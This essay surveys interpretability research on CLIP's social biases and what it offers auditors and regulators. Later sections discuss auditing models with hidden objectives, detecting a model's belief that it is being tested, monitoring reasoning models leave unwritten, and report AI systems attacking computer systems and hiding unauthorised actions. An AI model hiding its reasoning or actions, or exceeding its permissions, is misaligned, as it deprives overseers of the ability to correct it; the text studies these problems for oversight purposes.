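| ViT-H/14 | 67.7 / 15.2 | 57.8 / 12.7 | 27.4 / 10.1 | 32.5 / 9.4 |

The new method helped most in the occupations with the worst gender gaps. Across all occupations, though, adjusting the captions worked slightly better in the two larger models. A gap can also shrink because accuracy falls for the favoured gender, so these figures alone don't show that CLIP got better at recognising the other gender.

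The team also tested the same heads on FairFace, using searches such as "a photo of an evil person". They measured bias with MaxSkew, the logarithm of the ratio of the most over-represented group's share of the search results to its fair share. If men make up 65% of the results and half of the collection, MaxSkew is ln(0.65/0.5) = 0.26, which the papers multiply by 100 to give 26. Switching off the heads lowered average MaxSkew from 31.3 to 16.8 in ViT-B, but only from 30.1 to 26.2 in ViT-L and from 13.3 to 12.0 in ViT-H.

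Yeo and colleagues found separate heads for the misleading link to backgrounds in Waterbirds, but the heads that pushed CLIP towards stereotyped occupations were the same ones that represented gender. Removing them therefore removes some of CLIP's information about gender along with the stereotype, which is a problem for anyone who needs that information, for example to describe a photograph to a blind user.

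The consistent heads in Madasu, Lal and Howard's study present a similar conflict, since they contribute to social bias as well as to accuracy.

### Women doctors and the label "nurse"

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 to classify 25,416 real photographs of people in 42 occupations from the FACET dataset. The model labelled 78.2% of female doctors and 39.4% of male doctors as nurses.

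To find the heads responsible, the researchers compared each head's average output for an occupation with the text vectors for that occupation and for groups such as "woman" or "older person". They also added these groups and occupations to TEXTSPAN's pool of descriptions. They identified four heads in the last layers. The table shows how mean-ablating these heads changed the results for doctors, in per cent.

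| | Women labelled doctor | Women labelled nurse | Men labelled doctor | Men labelled nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.4 | 78.2 | 37.2 | 39.4 |
| One head in layer 23 off | 26.3 | 60.9 | 38.3 | 37.8 |
| All four heads off | 29.6 | 55.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |

Most of the improvement came from a single head. But accuracy on actual nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the stereotype had also helped CLIP recognise them. Of the 19 occupations with significant gender differences, 11 improved and 7 got worse. The researchers therefore recommend using ablation to diagnose bias, not to correct it.

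The overall measure is Cramér's V, which is 0 if gender and predicted occupation are unrelated and 1 if the two genders have no predictions in common. It fell only from 0.381 to 0.362, while accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. The starting value can't be an average over the 19 occupations, since only two of them score that high. It may come from pooling all the pictures. If so, even a perfect classifier would score above zero, because the men and women in the photographs have different jobs, and the small drop would understate the improvement.

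Random heads from the same layers left V unchanged on average, which suggests that the four heads are special. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the team tried 2,400 combinations of two selection thresholds and kept the one that gave the lowest V on the test pictures, while the random heads were not selected this way. The large change for women doctors is harder to explain by luck.

The same procedure failed for age. CLIP recognised 89.3% of the young guards but 44.8% of the older ones, and switching off three "age" heads did not improve recognition of the older guards. There were only 29 older guards, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The head in layer 23 that mattered most for gender was also on the age list, and switching it off slightly widened the recognition gap between young and older guards.

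### Switching off learned features

Sparse autoencoders offer smaller units than heads. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, trained one on the output of CLIP's image encoder using FairFace pictures. They looked for features that were active on at least 90% of the pictures of one group but of no other group, and set the strongest to zero. They then mixed the reconstructed vector with the original:

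new vector = α × reconstruction + (1 − α) × original

With α at 0.6, MaxSkew for gender in ViT-B/16 fell from 33.5 to 21.5 on searches for occupations and from 32.5 to 18.3 on stereotypes. It did not improve on activities, rising from 19.8 to 20.0.

The paper attributes these gains to switching off the gender features, but its control experiment gave almost the same gender skew when random features were switched off (14.1) as when the gender features were (13.9). Almost all of the benefit must therefore come from replacing part of the vector with a reconstruction, which loses information of many kinds. At an α of 1, accuracy on a set of ten easy ImageNet categories dropped from 99.5% to 59.1%, and a model that tells pictures apart poorly will also return fairly balanced search results.

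The evidence is stronger for age and race. Switching off age features lowered age skew to 83.2, compared with 95.8 after switching off random features, and switching off race features lowered racial skew from 61.0 to 55.8. Switching off features for one attribute can also change the skew for others. With α at 1, switching off the age features also reduced gender skew but raised racial skew from 57.6 to 63.0.

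### Where the bias remains

After the four heads were ablated, the model still labelled women doctors as nurses 18.6 points more often than men doctors. Later layers can't have caused this by compensating for the ablation (self-repair), because Yasser and colleagues replaced only the heads' direct contributions to the output. Other parts of the image encoder must already have been contributing to the difference.

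The text encoder also contributes to bias. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) compares debiasing each of CLIP's encoders separately. In one test, correcting the image encoder reduced the gender gap to zero, while correcting only the text encoder left a gap of 0.052. In PaliGemma 2, a model that answers questions about pictures, the text side was the main source of bias. An and colleagues also found differences between models. Editing the text encoder reduced gender skew more in ViT-B/16, while editing the image encoder reduced it more in a version of ViT-L/14.

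None of these corrections change the training data. Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025) found in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* that datasets filtered to improve performance tend to produce more biased CLIP models. Anyone who trains a new model on such data will probably have to look for the biased heads again.

OpenAI expected the biases to persist whether people used CLIP directly or trained it further. There is strong evidence that they persist in direct use. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely faces from different groups match positive and negative words, and then what CLIP-type models retrieve for those faces. The average correlation between the two was 0.83 over 114 analyses. Both measures use the same vectors, so a high correlation is unsurprising,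 but it means that biased vectors produce biased search results.

Further training makes the outcome much less predictable. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) attached 29 CLIP models to language models and trained them to answer questions or write captions. They found no consistent relationship between a CLIP model's bias and that of the system built on it. The training made the models' image representations more alike, which may have hidden any effect of their original biases. The resulting systems can still be biased, and choosing a less biased CLIP model doesn't reliably make them fairer.

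Even among CLIP models alone, the ranking by gender bias depended on the pictures used. The model with the fourth-lowest bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars. A correction that works on portraits may therefore fail on other photographs.

Editing the encoder inside a finished system has reduced bias somewhat. LLaVA-1.5 originally answered 62% of prompts significantly differently for men and women. An and colleagues reduced this to 50% by setting α to 0.6, with no loss of performance on a general test.

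Finding the right place for such an edit is harder in a larger model. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a photograph showed, for example, a female doctor. They measured how much the answer depended on each layer's activations, then weakened six layers one at a time. Weakening the layer with the second-largest influence had almost no effect on their bias score. Across the six layers, the correlation between influence and effect was 0.33, although six is too few for a reliable estimate. The researchers also warn that weakening the image encoder may make the model answer "no" more often, which could be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

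### Who decides what a neuron means

All this work relies on someone deciding which group a neuron, head or picture belongs to. For example, OpenAI calls the neuron linked to terrorism a "Middle East" neuron, while the 2021 study describes what seems to be the same neuron as a "terrorism/Islam" neuron. The first name suggests a bias about a region and the second a bias about a religion, so an auditor who relied on one might never test for the other.

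Goh and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked the cultural knowledge to interpret the differences between the three Africa neurons, but they offered a guess about one. The neuron that responds most to "Ghana" has some of its most negative values for weapons, and they wondered whether CLIP had learned that Ghana is peaceful. Someone from the region might have a better explanation, or might see no pattern.

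The team found an outsider's view of Russia in the model. The neurons that respond to Russia on a map, taken together, also respond strongly to Pepe the frog, a cartoon that white nationalists in the United States have used as a symbol. The team doubted that Russians would associate Pepe with their country and described the result as Russia "as understood by the US".

Behavioural audits have the same weakness. The FairFace test uses seven races and two genders. The CLIP team called such categories reductive and said it used them only to compare its results with earlier work. Yasser and colleagues included descriptions of non-binary people when they searched for attention heads, but FACET has only 55 pictures of non-binary people in those occupations, too few to test whether the correction helps or harms them.

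The assumptions remain even when a language model makes the choice. Yeo and colleagues tried an existing method that asks a language model to list features that might mislead a classifier. The method barely reduced the gender gaps, and they suspect that the language model's safeguards kept it from naming gender as a possible source of bias.

For the Africa neurons, it would be better to ask people from several African countries to sort the pictures without seeing the activations or the existing labels. If their groups differed from the OpenAI team's, researchers could test which grouping better predicts each neuron's response to new pictures.

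## What this analysis can offer to accountability

A company is accountable for a model if others can make it explain what the model does, check the explanation and demand a remedy. People who ask for "transparency" may want to know how the company built the model, why the model made a particular decision, or what mechanism produces its decisions. Reverse-engineering CLIP mainly provides knowledge of the mechanism.

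### Who needs to know what

Disclosure covers the training data, the training method and the results of the company's own tests. OpenAI disclosed CLIP's loss, its network designs and many test results, but not the 400 million pictures and captions it was trained on. The neurons give some hints about this data. Every CLIP model has a Donald Trump neuron, which suggests that he appeared often in the training data. But studying neurons can't establish whether a photographer agreed to the use of a picture.

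Explaining a decision means accounting for a single result, such as CLIP labelling a photograph of a woman doctor "nurse". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "nurse" leads "doctor" by 0.020 in cosine similarity. The image vector is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so a researcher can divide this lead among them. Suppose one attention head contributes 0.012 and everything else contributes 0.008. With CLIP's scaling factor of 100, "nurse" gets a probability of 88% when the two labels are compared. If the head favours neither label on average, replacing its contribution with that average lowers the probability to 69%. The head supplied most of the lead, but CLIP would have chosen "nurse" without it. An explanation that named only this head would mislead the doctor, because she would reasonably expect fixing it to change her label.

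Understanding CLIP's mechanism means knowing what a component does across many pictures. For instance, knowing that certain attention heads carry information about written text lets people predict errors on pictures nobody has tried yet.

| | Disclosure | Explanation of one decision | Knowledge of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Already has it | To trace a reported error | To correct the error and foresee others |
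| Outside auditor | To choose suitable tests | To check a complaint | To test a claim about what causes an error |
| Regulator | To check that the company met its duties | To judge whether the person got a proper answer | Occasionally, usually through an auditor |
| Affected person | To learn that a model was involved | To contest the result | Hardly ever |

The doctor needs to know that a model labelled her photograph, roughly why it chose that label, and who can correct it. She has no use for the number that identifies an attention head, but she may benefit if an auditor uses it to show that the company's correction did not fix the error.

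A regulator can often act on a model's behaviour alone. If a model labels women doctors as nurses twice as often as it does men doctors, that is a problem whatever the cause. The mechanism matters when a company makes a claim about it, for example that the model does not use gender or that the error comes from a few bad photographs.

### The case for looking inside

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 catalogue of CLIP's neurons, argued for this kind of research in an interview with the *80,000 Hours* podcast that August. Tests catch the problems somebody thought to test for, whereas a person who studies a model's parts may find problems nobody expected. For example, studying one of CLIP's neurons gave the OpenAI team the idea of attacking the model by printing dollar signs over photographs of dogs, which ordinary collections of dog photographs don't include.

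But a suspicious neuron only indicates a possible problem, and a regulator can't judge how serious that problem is without an error rate. Olah's argument is therefore a better reason to use neurons to decide what to test than to skip testing.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that nobody can set firm limits on the behaviour of a model they don't understand. He says this keeps such models out of financial and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could do great harm. For some decisions in this work, such as whether to grant a mortgage, the law also requires an explanation. He hopes that by 2027 researchers will have something like a brain scan that can reveal most of a model's problems.

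One reply is that people already rely on things they don't understand. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it did. On this view, a careful trial of a model is worth more than a theory of how it works internally. The comparison is fair as long as the model is used on the kinds of cases that were in the trial, but it is weaker when someone is trying to make the model fail. For example, a trial on ordinary fruit would not have included an apple with "iPod" written on it.

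Amodei also mentions an experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a language model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the flaw. A fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. This is good evidence that auditors need more than a model's answers to their questions, but it doesn't show that they need to study neurons. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained strong clues, so disclosure of that data may have helped them as much as access to the model's internals did.

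A newer tool separates the two a little better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary text and a second to reconstruct the activations from that text. Both were rewarded according to how accurate the reconstruction was. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with this tool than without it, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

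The texts are easy to read, which is a large advantage for an auditor but also a danger, because nothing in training directly rewards the descriptions for being true. Two models that learn together could in principle settle on wording that helps the reconstruction but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. In one case, the tool indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, although the model had not said so.

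### The case against relying on it

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would rather people used interpretable models for high-stakes decisions than tried to explain opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation of an opaque model is always partly wrong, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person asking for it may not know which group they are in.

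Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Rudin describes a model with only three rules that is about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts none. A defendant can check every step and point out, say, that the court has counted an offence twice. The short list also makes it easy for people to object to using age and sex at all.

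However, three rules can't recognise a bird from 150,000 pixel values. Rudin and her colleagues have built ProtoPNet, an image network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. A person can see which parts matched, but an ordinary convolutional network still computes how alike they are, so it may remain unclear whether a match rests on colour, shape or something irrelevant. Sparse CLIP, which has readable output features, is another step towards what Rudin wants. It classified about as well as an ordinary CLIP model but was worse at retrieval.

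Rudin's complaint about unfaithful explanations also applies to some of the research on CLIP. It applies to sparse autoencoders, which only approximate CLIP's activations, and to verbal labels, since "location" describes only some of what a location head contributes. It doesn't apply to switching that head off, which changes CLIP itself and shows how it behaves without the head. An auditor can therefore be confident in the result of switching off a head and still doubt the head's label. For decisions about people that depend on a few recorded facts, though, Rudin seems right, and it is sensible to avoid using a network like CLIP.

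In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) writes that he doesn't expect current research, in interpretability or anything else, to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. His doubts carry particular weight because he leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He still considers interpretability worth funding as one layer of defence among several.

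Reliability matters most when an auditor finds nothing. Suppose an auditor tests a model on 300 randomly chosen photographs of labelled objects, and the model gets every one right. If the true error rate were 1% or higher, this would happen at most about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. The auditor can therefore put an upper limit on the error rate for photographs of that kind. An auditor who searches thousands of neurons and finds none for written text can't calculate such a limit, because the information may be spread over many neurons or one of the neurons may be mislabelled.

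Nanda argues against dropping interpretability on these grounds, since tests of behaviour are unreliable too. The limit in the example holds only for photographs chosen in the same way, and an attacker will choose them differently. The two methods fail for different reasons, so using both should catch more problems than using either alone.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that whatever people want to achieve with interpretability, there is probably a better way to achieve it without interpretability. This was true for protecting CLIP from misleading labels, where blurring the text worked better than switching off attention heads. The argument is less convincing for an auditor who wants to know what caused an error, because blurring the text can't trace the error to any part of the model.

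A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubts that anyone could convince other people that an AI system is deceptive without evidence from its behaviour. This problem matters even more for accountability, because a judge or a minister is unlikely to accept a list of neurons as proof. The better CLIP studies avoid it by showing how the model behaves. If a model labels an apple an iPod, then labels it an apple again when a few attention heads are switched off, a person can understand the result without knowing what an attention head is.

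### From a full account to monitoring

Two of the largest groups in the field have scaled back their goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems where it could measure progress. In a summary of an interview with Nanda, Wiblin writes that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

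Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be a complete understanding of how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text have made better progress. Anthropic uses them for monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

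One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations may catch some of the reasoning that the text leaves out.

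The other reason is close to ordinary accountability. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Lindsey writes that after such an incident, investigators need to find the root cause and explain it in terms the public can follow. This is a smaller task than explaining the whole model, because investigators only have to establish what led to one action, and they can test their explanation by rerunning the situation with changes.

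All of this concerns language models. Unlike them, CLIP writes no reasoning that a monitor could read, so anyone who wants to know why it gave an answer has to vary the picture or examine the activations. CLIP is also much smaller, and anyone can download and study it, whereas Anthropic investigates its own models. A company that examines its own model after an accident has an interest in the result, and outsiders can check its account only if they have access to the model.

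### What an auditor must have access to

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access by what the auditor can do. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access means documents, code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. The paper argues that a serious audit needs both white-box and outside-the-box access. With gradients, for instance, auditors can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, rather than guessing, as they must with black-box access.

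Nearly every experiment on CLIP in the earlier sections depends on white-box access. Someone who could only send pictures to CLIP and read the percentages could have discovered the iPod error and measured how often CLIP labels women doctors as nurses. But they could not have switched off a head, traced a neuron's contribution or found that ten neurons produce the abnormal patches.

Companies object that white-box access could leak valuable weights or help attackers. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises, or through an interface that runs their experiments without giving them the weights. An interface that returned activations and let auditors replace them would be enough for most of the CLIP experiments. The interface would not help if the company could choose which layers to expose, because the cause of a behavior might be in another layer.

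The timing of OpenAI's CLIP releases limited what outsiders could investigate. In March 2021 the company released RN50x4, the model in the neuron study. The Decoder reported that OpenAI hoped this release would help it decide whether and how to publish a more powerful version. OpenAI did not release ViT-L/14, the model in its own FairFace audit, until 2022. For about a year, people could read that this model gave non-human labels to 14.4% of the Black faces, but nobody outside the company could look for the components responsible.

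OpenAI also published a catalogue called Microscope, which displays the neurons of well-known vision models. Each neuron has its own web address. OpenAI explained that this lets other people quickly check a claim about a neuron and know which model it refers to, since InceptionV1 alone had five versions. The catalogue also saves a lot of computing, because producing the pictures for a whole model can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov added CLIP to Microscope, according to the contributor notes of Goh and colleagues.

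An auditor should not depend on this catalogue today. OpenAI's announcement of Microscope is still online, but the catalogue itself may no longer work. Analytics India Magazine quoted a statement on the site that its main value lay in "persistent, shared artefacts", but a company can stop providing these. The code that OpenAI released for some of the 2021 study's diagrams had not been updated for four years when Ecosyste.ms checked it in April 2025, and old code often stops running on new software.

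The weights are a much safer basis for accountability, because anyone with the RN50x4 file can check that dollar signs activate neuron 1330. An auditor should therefore keep a copy of the weights, the test pictures and the code, and record the weights file's checksum, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file.

It is harder to say what auditors would find in the leading commercial models. Goodfire's recent claims about readable neurons come from open models, and as testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the labs knows whether Goodfire's methods would work on their secret architectures.

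### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act uses "transparency" for several duties. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is about telling people that AI is involved. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one.

Article 53 covers general-purpose models. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers must publish a summary of the training data, give documentation to companies that build on the model, and keep technical documentation for the authorities. The technical documentation must cover the architecture, the training method, and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable", among other things. That phrase is the closest the article comes to requiring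 information about a model's internals, and a developer can satisfy it without describing what any neuron does. Many open models are exempt from most of the documentation duties.

The most capable general-purpose models also fall under Article 55, which requires their developers to evaluate them and test them against attacks. Under Article 92, the Commission can carry out its own evaluations and demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The Commission could examine activations as part of an evaluation, but it is not obliged to. Its enforcement powers for these models started on 2 August 2026.

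CLIP on its own probably falls outside these rules. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video, and CLIP can't generate any of these. If CLIP is the vision part of a large chatbot, the duties apply to the chatbot's developer.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applications, to reach a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. However, it depends on which systems count as high-risk, and the Commission's digital omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, moves the rules for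 these systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The same delay affects Article 13, which requires that organisations using a high-risk system can interpret its output.

The General Data Protection Regulation, an older law, already goes some way towards this. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court decided that people in this position are entitled to an explanation they can understand of which procedure and principles were actually applied to their data. It said that a complicated formula isn't enough, and that it may help to tell people how different data would have changed the result. This is another reason to doubt that a list of neurons would satisfy the law, although an auditor could use neurons to check whether the company's simple explanation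 is true.

The newest commitments in the United States are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up their own safety teams and engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They have also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the underlying accord as "nonbinding".

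The "internal controls" are company procedures unrelated to activations. They are meant partly to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Reuters does not mention any commitment to give the auditors weights, activations or training data. An auditor with black-box access could probably meet the terms as reported.

Neither the EU articles nor the American commitments require evidence about what happens inside a model, but both allow it. An auditor with access can submit such evidence to support a finding about the model's behaviour.

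### A sample audit entry

The finding about doctors and nurses is a good example of what such a submission could contain, because it concerns real photographs and a recognisable harm. All results in this entry come from the study by Yasser and colleagues.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | One attention head in layer 23 of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 |
| Proposed label | Contributes to a link between gender and occupation |
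| Evidence for the label | The head's average output for an occupation resembles the text vectors for both the occupation and a gender |
| Causal test | With the head's direct contribution averaged out, the share of women doctors labelled "nurse" fell from 78.2% to 60.9% |
| Effect on users | A photo search that relies on these labels would miss most women doctors |
| Side effects of the fix | The recognition gap between young and older guards widened slightly; with three more heads off, accuracy on real nurses fell by 5.4 points |
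| Remaining doubt | The researchers chose their settings on the test pictures, and most women doctors still got the wrong label |

The label in the second row is deliberately cautious. It avoids "gender bias head" because the same head was also on the researchers' list for age, and because a reader might conclude that the bias is only in this head. The entry should also give the checksum of the weights and the exact list of photographs, so the company can repeat the test and dispute it.

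The auditor could reduce the main doubt by fixing all the settings in advance and testing new photographs. If the drop from 78.2% to 60.9% is real, about 55 photographs of women doctors would be enough to make it twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. This estimate is cautious because it treats the results with and without the head as separate samples, although both use the same photographs.

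The damage is harder to measure than the benefit. If the model originally recognised 80% of nurses (a figure invented for this example), the auditor would need about 480 photographs of nurses to detect a loss of 5.4 points with the same confidence. An auditor who tested only 55 of each could easily confirm the improvement and miss the loss. The entry should report the number of photographs behind every row, including rows where the auditor found no effect.

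The company might answer that it has since switched off the head. But the model would still label 60.9% of the women doctors as nurses, so the auditor would have to retest the corrected version on doctors, nurses and the age groups. If the company then claimed that the remaining errors came from the photographs, the auditor could compare the model's results for men and women in similar clothes and settings, which requires no access to the model's internals.
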